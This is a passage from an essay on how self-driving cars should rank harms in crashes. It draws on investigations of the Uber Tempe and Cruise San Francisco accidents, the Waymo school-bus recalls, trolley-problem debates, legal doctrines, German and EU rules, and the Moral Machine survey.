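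Strict priority works better with rules about the car's own conduct. A car cannot rule out hitting a cyclist, but it can keep its speed below 30 km/h and leave a gap of 1.5 metres with near certainty, especially if it allows a margin for measurement error. Strict priority can work for rules like these because many paths comply with them fully, so lower-priority rules can be used to choose between those paths. The argument from risk then applies to the people who set the numbers. A gap of 2 metres would be safer than 1.5, and 3 metres safer still, so whoever settles on 1.5 has already judged the remaining danger worth accepting to let cars pass.

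## When the car misreads the situation

A rule that keeps cars 1.5 metres from cyclists protects only the cyclists that a car detects. When an automated car hurts someone, investigators therefore have to look for two kinds of fault. The rule may be bad, producing the wrong action even when the software has an accurate picture of the street, or the software may have applied a sound rule to a false picture. To tell these apart, investigators can work out what the rule would have made the car do if the picture had been accurate.

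Sometimes a crash can easily be traced to the car's misreading of the situation rather than to its rules. A robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, hit the back of a bus at about 10 mph after the bus pulled out from a stop and halted. The car braked too late, and Cruise traced this to an error in predicting how articulated vehicles (those built in two sections) move. Changing the rule against hitting vehicles would not have helped. The faults are harder to separate in the two best-documented serious accidents.

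### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's changing interpretation of her:

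| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
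| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people doing so. The software's error therefore came partly from hard-coded rules for interpreting the street.

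At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally recognised that something was in the car's way, and another set of rules then applied. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when it began.

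After the delay, the car would brake as hard as those limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Those braking rules were bad by the test above, because they would have produced the same result even if the software had known that the object was a person. In the ten-metre example, they would delay braking for longer than the 0.84 seconds before the impact.

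Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that automation tends to produce.

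Removing the delay would not have achieved much by itself. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But the limit on jerk would have made the braking build up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. By the same rough calculation, these changes would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph, a speed at which few pedestrians die.

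The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritise one system if both sent it braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

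Uber also corrected how the software interpreted a scene, so that it kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Either better braking rules or better perception alone would probably have saved her.

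### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to analyse the crash and published the results in a filing to California regulators (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) compiled a more critical timeline from the same material in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

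The woman had first crossed the robotaxi's lane. During those 2.6 seconds, the car sped up by 8 mph because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down, or do whatever else is needed, to protect someone in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then trapped her in the Nissan's lane. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other.

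The Nissan struck the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in full view of the robotaxi's camera. The robotaxi held its speed and then gently accelerated. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Its software issued a braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake when she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Even a very fast computer would have reacted slightly too late for that, though it could have reduced the impact speed. Exponent also thought the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before she landed. A rule to brake whenever a vehicle hits someone nearby would probably have prevented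 the second collision.

The dragging had a separate cause. Exponent's account gives the following sequence:

1. The car detected a collision, and its software looked up recently tracked objects to work out where the impact had occurred.
2. The lidar sensors used for this could see only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software recorded an impact on the side of the car instead of the front.
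3. For a side impact, the rules called for a pull-over into the outermost lane. For a frontal one, they would have called for an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map meant that the software did not accept this as a stopping place.
5. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again and reached 7.7 mph.
6. The woman's body impeded a wheel, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

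In Tempe, the changing classifications contributed to the crash. In San Francisco, the software also had trouble classifying the woman, but the error that led to the pull-over was about her location. Her classification made no difference because, after a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person.

If the car had had the correct location, the existing rule would have kept it still, so the fault seems to lie in its misreading of the situation. Cruise took this view when it recalled 950 cars to update their collision detection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise determined that a car with the update would have stayed still. Koopman thinks the rule was also wrong, because it let a car move off by itself after hitting something it presumed to be a person. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see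 and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving by then.

Koopman's objection can be put as a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car, $H$ the harm of dragging them, and $B$ the harm done by blocking the lane until somebody checks. Pulling over does less expected harm than waiting only if

$$pH < B, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{B}{H}$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. Cruise's car could not be that confident just after the collision, when the person was too close for its lidar to detect properly. Testing a rule only against the true facts is therefore not enough, because a rule that gives the right answer on those facts can still be a bad rule for a machine that often gets them wrong.

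### When stopping does harm

The obvious alternative is to stop when in doubt. Engineers call the stable state a car reaches after a fallback manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, because the standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

A stationary car can also be dangerous. Before the October accident, Cruise cars had blocked streets in San Francisco and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. A rule that always stops the car doesn't account for how much $B$ in the formula can vary. $B$ is small if the car blocks a quiet lane for ten seconds, but it may be very large if a fire engine is behind the car.

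Cruise's software sometimes braked unexpectedly because it had wrongly detected a risk ahead. Cruise told regulators in a later recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, that this could increase the risk of a close-following road user hitting its cars from behind. A designer who makes a car more cautious about pedestrians may therefore put its passenger, or a motorcyclist behind it, in more danger.

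Uncertainty can also stop many cars at once. One car waiting for advice is a minor nuisance, but dozens can keep ambulances out of a district. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm, and that a surge of requests had delayed the answers.

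A better fallback would treat the first few seconds after a collision differently from what follows. Koopman recommends that the car stay still at first and move only once somebody knows where everyone is. The car that hit the nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026 did something close to this. It stopped in its lane almost immediately, and according to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. In the Cruise accident, a bystander made the emergency call.

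But the rule still has to specify what the car should do if nobody answers. On a railway crossing, for example, waiting could be fatal.

### School buses and a reversed priority

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too soon. The cause was a conflict between rules in the software, which was already in use in cars carrying passengers.

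Waymo also programmed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault but no collisions.

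The car had misread the situation, but that was only part of the problem, because its rules were also in the wrong order. Even a car that is blocking a school bus should stay still while children are getting on or off. The instruction about priority vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so a bad order can go unnoticed until a change elsewhere brings two rules into conflict. Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. The instruction that caused the problem, like Cruise's pull-over, was meant to keep cars from obstructing others.

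Correcting the order did not end the problem. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that school officials in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. The latest was on 12 January, after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped that morning for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

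The new order of priority could not help there, because both the old rule and the new one depended on correct information about whether the bus's signals were active. Asking a person is reasonable when the car's information is uncertain, but the person may also be wrong. Human drivers on the spot did no better, since five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began to examine whether Waymo's recall had fixed the defect. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Either the repair was incomplete or, as the January incident suggests, the cars were also passing buses for other reasons.

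### How often cars choose a victim

None of these cases was a dilemma, because each car could have avoided or reduced the danger without shifting it to someone else. The published accounts of the Tempe and San Francisco accidents mention nobody who would have been endangered if the car had braked earlier. The Waymo cars that passed school buses did not have to choose between two people.

The NTSB also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars while they were driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car, and in another the car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the remaining case, an oncoming vehicle entered the Uber car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. This case is the most similar to the ten-metre example, but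 a human made the choice, and it was between hitting the oncoming vehicle and hitting a parked one.

NHTSA (2026) examined more recent crashes in which another vehicle struck an automated car from the side or at an angle, and sorted 272 of them by what the automated car was doing beforehand. Some had stopped, pulled in to collect passengers or parked, and a parked car's planner has no decision to make about whom to hit. In one case, a passenger opened a rear door into the path of a passing SUV.

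These figures suggest that dilemmas are a very small share of crashes, but crash records are a poor way to count them. A car that always brakes in its lane may hit a pedestrian it could have avoided by endangering its passenger. Unless the car stored the options it rejected, investigators will record an ordinary pedestrian collision. Crash records also leave out dilemmas that, by luck, didn't end in a crash.

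Developers can be too quick to dismiss rare events. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the woman after the Nissan hit her, and that the chief executive called the accident an "edge case". Cruise later estimated that, before its update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

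A single car driving 50,000 miles a year would take between 200 and 2,000 years to have such a collision. At the same annual mileage, Cruise's 950 cars would have had between one every two years and five a year, and a fleet of 100,000 would have between 50 and 500 a year. That estimate was for misjudged collisions, but the same arithmetic applies to dilemmas. If dilemmas arose only once in a billion miles, the fleet of 100,000 would still meet about five a year, and every car would apply the same rule.

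So developers have good reason to spend far more effort on perception and prediction than on choosing between victims. They should still examine that choice, because it affects five people a year, which is enough for someone to ask why the car chose as it did.

### Comparisons with human drivers

We can learn little from accidents like these about whether automated cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers. One way to find out is to compare what the car did in a particular crash with what a human driver would have done. Waymo did this for the Santa Monica crash, using a computer model of an attentive driver. The simulated driver hit the child at about 14 mph, while the real car had slowed to under 6 mph. The human driver's car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy.

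That is a large benefit from fast reactions. But the comparison begins when the child appears, so it leaves out the regulator's question of whether the car was cautious enough beforehand. The car had been travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, but according to the NTSB, the crash happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, and the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

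A rough calculation suggests that the car could have stopped in time if it had been travelling those 2 mph slower. With the reaction time and brakes from the ten-metre example, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph travels about 4.7 metres. From 15 mph, the same car would stop in about 4.2 metres, half a metre short of the child. The real braking may have been different, but even a small change in a speed rule could have prevented the collision, whereas faster reactions only made it less severe.

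The other method compares whole fleets by their injury crashes per mile driven. In December 2025, a Waymo spokesperson said the company's cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). By that figure, if human drivers injured pedestrians in 12 crashes, Waymo's cars would do so in one crash over the same distance.

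A fair comparison uses human drivers on similar roads, at similar times and in similar weather. It also allows for minor crashes that people never report to the police, since a robotaxi company records nearly everything its cars hit. These adjustments can change the result considerably, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain a twelvefold difference.

How well an injury rate can be estimated also depends on the number of miles driven. The San Francisco accident was the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, according to the company's filing. A single injury gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval running from roughly one injury per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which gives much better evidence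 about injuries. There is still little evidence about deaths, because American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

Software updates complicate the comparison further, because a fleet's record combines the results of many versions. After one release, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses too soon, and millions of good miles with earlier versions could not have revealed that fault. An injury rate would not have revealed it afterwards either, because the 24 violations that Austin's schools had counted by January would add nothing to the rate unless a car hit a child.

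## Who decides which harm comes first

Injury rates can show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, but they cannot determine whom a car should protect when every available action will hurt somebody. The car needs a priority order that ranks the harms, chosen by people entitled to choose for everyone on the road. Those people may not choose the best ranking, since a parliament can impose a poor one while a philosopher with an excellent one has no right to impose it. People have mostly looked for an order in judgements about trolley cases, in the law and in surveys of the public.

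### Killing and letting die

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Holding a swimmer under water is worse than failing to throw a rope, even if the swimmer drowns either way. Foot explained this by distinguishing negative duties not to harm people from positive duties to help them, which are generally weaker. The tram driver has only negative duties to weigh, whereas a surgeon who killed a visitor to save five patients would break a negative duty to fulfil positive ones.

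If Foot was right, not hitting people should take priority for a car over rescuing them from other dangers. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) gives the example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let the motorcyclist hit and kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but deflecting the motorcycle away from the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, although more people will die, because requiring it to kill the rider would be too demanding.

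In the ten-metre example, a car that brakes in its lane still hits the pedestrian, just as the tram kills five people if the driver does nothing. Braking makes the impact less severe, but the car causes it rather than merely letting the pedestrian come to harm. All three actions therefore count as doing harm, so the distinction between doing harm and allowing it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

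Programming the choice beforehand makes this clearer. A human driver who freezes can say that they did not choose anything. Engineers cannot say this about a car that stays in its lane, because they chose that behaviour months earlier, as deliberately as they would have chosen a swerve. But it would go too far to count everything a programmed car does as killing, including braking while the motorcyclist skids into the crowd. One reasonable test is whether the victims would have been safe if the car had not been there. The pedestrian in the ten-metre example would have been safe, but the crowd would not. By this test, a company that programs its cars to stay out of other people's accidents is letting people die, not killing them.

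Keeling also discusses a more precise principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Roughly, an act that kills one person may be justified if the death is part of the same event that saves a larger number, but not if it is merely a means of saving them. This permits someone to turn a trolley onto a side track where one person is standing, but not to push a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops it. In the ten-metre example, turning the wheel saves the pedestrian and would do so even if there were no wall, so the passenger's injury is not a means of saving the pedestrian. But the principle is about saving a larger number, and steering into the wall endangers one person to save one other.

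### The dispute over trolley cases

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that programming a car for crashes differs from a trolley case in three important ways:

- **The decision.** Someone standing at a switch has to decide alone, in seconds, from a handful of facts. People who program cars decide together and in advance, and can take many more facts into account.
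- **Responsibility.** Trolley cases leave out who caused the danger and who will answer for the deaths. Both matter after a real crash.
- **Risk.** The person at the switch knows what will happen on each track, while a car has only probabilities.

Nyholm and Smids describe a self-driving car with five passengers that can escape an oncoming lorry only by mounting the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. They think engineers who left a car without instructions for such a situation would be unjustifiably failing to take responsibility for what happens in traffic.

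In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) doubts that such situations can arise in quite this form. In a trolley case, the car cannot avoid a collision but still has enough control to choose the victim. At low speed the car may have that control, but the harms will be unequal, because an impact that kills a pedestrian may only injure a passenger whose car hits a wall. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the car will probably have too little control to choose.

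The ten-metre example partly supports this, since the car can barely steer clear of the pedestrian in time. But there is still a choice to make when the harms are unequal, and a priority order has to deal with those cases. Himmelreich presents the tension as a worry rather than a proof, and accepts that even very rare situations will eventually occur.

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip the road and how little information the car will have. If so, the car in the ten-metre example should brake, and nobody has to rank the victims. This is a good argument for braking by default, but it becomes weaker as cars get better at recognising what is beside the road and predicting what would happen if they hit it.

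Keeling replies to the critics that trolley cases would be useful even if none ever happened. Physicists use the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space, although no such gas exists. Trolley cases simplify moral choices in a similar way. If preventing harm were all that mattered, the surgeon ought to kill the visitor and use his organs to save the patients. Most people reject that, so something else must matter too, and it presumably still matters on a road. Keeling also argues that a designer dealing with risk has to settle how good or bad each outcome is before weighting it by its probability, and that trolley cases can help with that first step.

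That reply works well for a car that adds up expected losses. It is less convincing for anyone who gives the duty not to kill strict priority, because a ban on killing does not translate easily into a rule about a 0.9 in a million risk of killing. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley-style description of a crash and return the permitted actions. Keeling concedes that cars could not use them, partly because they require knowledge that a car will not have. Keeling would instead use trolley cases to work out what matters, such as harm, fairness or rights, and have engineers and philosophers take this into account in the design. This is sensible, but it does not rank the considerations.

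Himmelreich's most important objection is about authority. People disagree deeply about trolley cases, and a society that values this diversity needs a compromise that people with different moral views can accept. Himmelreich therefore sees the choice of rules for cars as a political problem. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since a society could agree on an immoral rule. Both points seem right. A philosopher who found the correct order of harms would still have to persuade others to adopt it. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) shows that philosophers still disagreed even about whether the comparison with trolleys is helpful.

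### Necessity and the duty of care

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a crash very like the ten-metre example. A car cannot stop in time, and the driver can steer left or right, but there are people ahead and on both sides. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for the resulting death, and answered "certainly not". This does not help a programmer, because Kohler was asking how to treat a person who had already acted in an emergency. A court could excuse any of the three choices without recommending one.

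The defence of necessity is more informative because it compares harms. It allows someone to admit breaking a law but argue that they had to do so to prevent something worse. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio examined the doctrine in connection with killing by autonomous vehicles, and D'Amato and colleagues used it in their principles for cars. In Florida, for example, a defendant has to meet these conditions:

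1. The defendant reasonably believed there was an emergency, and did not cause it intentionally.
2. The emergency threatened significant and imminent harm to the defendant or someone else.
3. The defendant had no other reasonable way to avoid that harm.
4. The harm avoided outweighed the harm caused.

A Californian judge, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, wrote that citizens need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". This necessity defence easily covers crossing a solid line into an empty lane. Swerving into the wall is less clearly covered, because it replaces a 0.30 risk of serious injury to the pedestrian with a 0.20 risk to the passenger. Swerving into the oncoming car creates a total risk of 0.28, and a jury could hardly be confident that this was better than 0.30. It is unclear how far a company could rely on the defence if it had planned the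 swerve years in advance.

D'Amato and colleagues avoid such comparisons by counting any collision as a harm, however mild or severe, and by forbidding the car to breach its duty of care to one person to help another. They turn that duty into distances. Around the car is a duty-of-care zone, which marks the smallest acceptable gap to other road users and changes with speed and road conditions. Inside it is a collision zone, which is the car itself plus a margin for sensor error. When the planner predicts that someone will enter the collision zone, it looks for a path in this order:

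1. Avoid the collision, stay out of everyone's way and obey the traffic code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but pass closer than usual to the person in danger.
3. Break the code to avoid the collision, provided that this brings nobody else into the duty-of-care zone and the car can then return to lawful driving or stop safely.
4. If none of these is possible, brake and steer as hard as necessary to soften the collision, while still keeping the required distance from everyone else.

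In the ten-metre example, the car reaches the fourth step and brakes in its lane. This procedure is much easier to program than a comparison of injuries, but it can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an empty parked car stood where the wall is, and scraping along it would save the pedestrian at little risk to the passenger. D'Amato and colleagues write that a car facing one imminent collision will not intentionally create another to resolve it. Taken literally, this means the car would hit the pedestrian to spare the parked car. A jury applying Florida's conditions would surely have accepted the damage to the parked car.

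The strongest argument for D'Amato and colleagues' approach is that it rests on the duty of care, which legislatures and courts developed over a century, so no engineer has to decide whose life matters more. But the strict version, in which the car may never shift danger to anyone else, is their own interpretation of that duty. It also suits carmakers. Gerdes, who developed the principles with colleagues at Ford, told Stanford HAI that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. The carmakers' interest does not make the rule wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to approve it.

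Liability can also create priorities that nobody intended. Himmelreich points out that American courts base damages for a death partly on the income the victim's dependants lose. A company that wanted the same expected payouts everywhere would have its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. Training a car on human driving carries a similar danger, because drivers' willingness to give way to pedestrians varies with the pedestrian's race, age and income. In both cases the car could favour some groups of people over others even if its software contained no explicit rule about them.

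### Germany's rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing rules for these choices. In 2016 its government asked an ethics commission, which included lawyers and philosophers, to propose principles for automated driving. The commission's report of 2017 contains several rules about unavoidable harm:

- Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property.
- A car must not choose between people by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
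- A real choice between one life and another depends on the situation, so no standard answer is possible.
- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

The fourth rule comes close to contradicting itself, and the commission's members disagreed about it. Their reasoning relied partly on a ruling by Germany's constitutional court about shooting down a hijacked plane. The court held that sacrificing the innocent people on board would treat them as mere instruments for saving others. But a car usually compares probabilities of injury, whereas shooting down the plane would kill its passengers for certain.

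The commission also reasoned that nobody knows in advance who the victims of a crash will be. If a rule reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later harms. So when several people were already in danger, the commission thought a car might be allowed to hit fewer of them.

This argument works less well for the ten-metre example, where a rule that sends the car into the wall reduces the total risk but not everyone's risk. Someone who is equally likely to be the pedestrian or the passenger benefits, because their risk of serious injury in such a crash falls from 0.15 to 0.10. Someone who only ever walks benefits more, because their risk falls from 0.30 to zero. But someone who only ever rides in the car goes from no risk to a risk of 0.20.

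The last of the commission's rules does not settle the matter either. The oncoming driver seems uninvolved, so the car should not swerve left. The passenger helps to create the risk by using the car, which counts in favour of hitting the wall. But the pedestrian has just stepped into the road, so it is unclear whether they count as uninvolved.

In 2021 Germany passed an act on autonomous driving that turned some of these rules into law. A car must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority, and must not weigh people by personal characteristics when every alternative endangers a life. The act leaves out the ban on offsetting victims, but it does not require cars to save the larger number either. A 2022 decree added that a car must not prioritise its occupants' protection over other people's. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", because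 a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

In the ten-metre example, these rules would make the own-passenger-first order illegal. They could also make a car that minimises total risk brake instead of swerving. This would happen if the ban on personal characteristics covers estimates of injury as well as judgements of worth, because the car would then have to use the average adult's risk of 0.19 for the pedestrian, not the 63-year-old's 0.30.

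But the act does not clearly require a car to minimise total harm. A car that put fault first would also brake, and might comply just as well. German law puts life before property, which settles the case of the parked car in the opposite way to D'Amato and colleagues' principles. Where all the possible victims are people, the law leaves manufacturers with several possible orders of priority.

### Rules elsewhere

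The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles are similar. They forbid weighing people by personal characteristics or ranking the lives of people outside the car below those of people inside. They also require designers to take road users' vulnerability into account. This requirement is in tension with the first ban, because old age makes a pedestrian more vulnerable but is also a personal characteristic. A sensible reading is that a car may treat pedestrians as more vulnerable than people in cars, but may not treat an old pedestrian differently from a young one. This reading gives some support to swerving into the wall in the ten-metre example.

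The EU's rules require cars to minimise risks to their occupants and other road users, but they do not specify whether a car should steer towards a smaller group to save a larger one. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had declined in 2020 to prescribe answers to such dilemmas and recommended involving the public.

The UN's regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one. This is close to the duty-of-care approach, and it has no rule for choosing between collisions when all of them are harmful. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is useful for speed and attention, but careful drivers could disagree about whether to hit a pedestrian or a wall.

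The United States has no federal or state rule about dilemmas. Arizona requires a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition if its automated system fails, but this doesn't apply to the car in the ten-metre example, whose system is working. As of late 2026, none of these rules gives a car a complete order for choosing between people, so manufacturers still have to decide the cases the rules leave open.

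### What people want from other people's cars

Governments could try to fill those gaps by asking the public. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people outside, but preferred not to buy such cars themselves. Himmelreich describes this as a social dilemma. If self-driving cars are safer overall, a rule that people find morally right could lead to more deaths by discouraging them from using the cars.

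The finding is a good reason not to let owners choose the setting. Each owner might choose to protect the passenger, even if all of them would rather walk among cars that protected pedestrians. Evidence about what people would buy applies less to robotaxis, whose passengers choose a ride and may never think about its crash settings. People's approval of saving the larger number also does not apply to the ten-metre example, where swerving into the wall endangers one person to save one.

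The same researchers helped create the Moral Machine, an MIT website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do. In each scenario, the car could stay on course or swerve, and each choice killed someone. Visitors saw 13 scenarios in a session. One was random, and the other 12 tested the effect of species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two scenarios for each. The software could generate about 26 million scenarios, with characters that included doctors, homeless people, criminals, babies and cats.

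The researchers published their results in 2018, after collecting about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The clearest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also tended to favour pedestrians over passengers, and those who crossed the road legally over those who did not. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three groups with similar answers:

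| Countries | How their answers differed |
|---|---|
| North America and many European countries | Stronger preference for staying on course |
| Many East Asian and Islamic countries | Weaker preference for the young; stronger preference for people obeying the law |
| Latin America and some French-speaking countries | Stronger preference for women and for young, fit and high-status people; weaker preference for humans over pets |

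People in poorer countries were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they were used to weaker enforcement. In countries with greater economic inequality, people were more inclined to save those of higher status.

These preferences conflict in the ten-metre example. Favouring pedestrians over passengers supports steering into the wall, while favouring a car that stays on course supports braking. If the pedestrian crossed illegally, that also supports braking. A designer could estimate the strength of each preference and add them up, but would then have to choose between one set of weights for the whole world and a different set for each country. Many of the regional differences concern age, gender, fitness and status, which German and EU rules forbid a car to use as criteria.

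The experiment is also poor evidence about what people would want from real cars. The visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. They knew exactly who would die and could see that one pedestrian was an executive and another homeless, which no car could reliably detect. Krügel and a co-author repeat the common criticism that fixed dilemmas neglect risk. They see connected cars as a chance to manage risk more deliberately than human drivers do. Himmelreich adds that people's intuitions are less trustworthy in such abstract and unfamiliar situations.

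The format also forced people to discriminate. If a scenario made visitors choose between an old woman and a young one, they could not ask the car to ignore age. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let people choose to treat both sides equally, and most did. The earlier answers may therefore show whom people would save if they had to choose, but not that they want cars to make such choices.

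D'Amato and colleagues note that American survey respondents tended to let the elderly, the obese and people with criminal records die, and they doubt that results like these are ethical at all. A majority's dislike of a group is a bad reason to program cars to hit its members. Surveys are more useful for finding out which rules the public would refuse to accept, and a legislature can consider that without requiring cars to follow the answers.

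### Ranking claims openly

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes ethical valence theory, an attempt to combine moral theory with public opinion. The theory applies when every action the car could take would endanger its passengers or someone else, or break a traffic rule. Each person has a claim on the car, which is stronger the more severely a collision would injure them. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much priority society gives people in their position. Designers could, for instance, give pedestrians a higher valence than passengers because pedestrians are more vulnerable.

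A "moral profile" then determines how the car combines claims and valences. Evans and colleagues describe two:

- A *risk-averse altruist* protects the person with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the passenger is not severe.
- A *threshold egoist* protects the passenger, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence is not severe.

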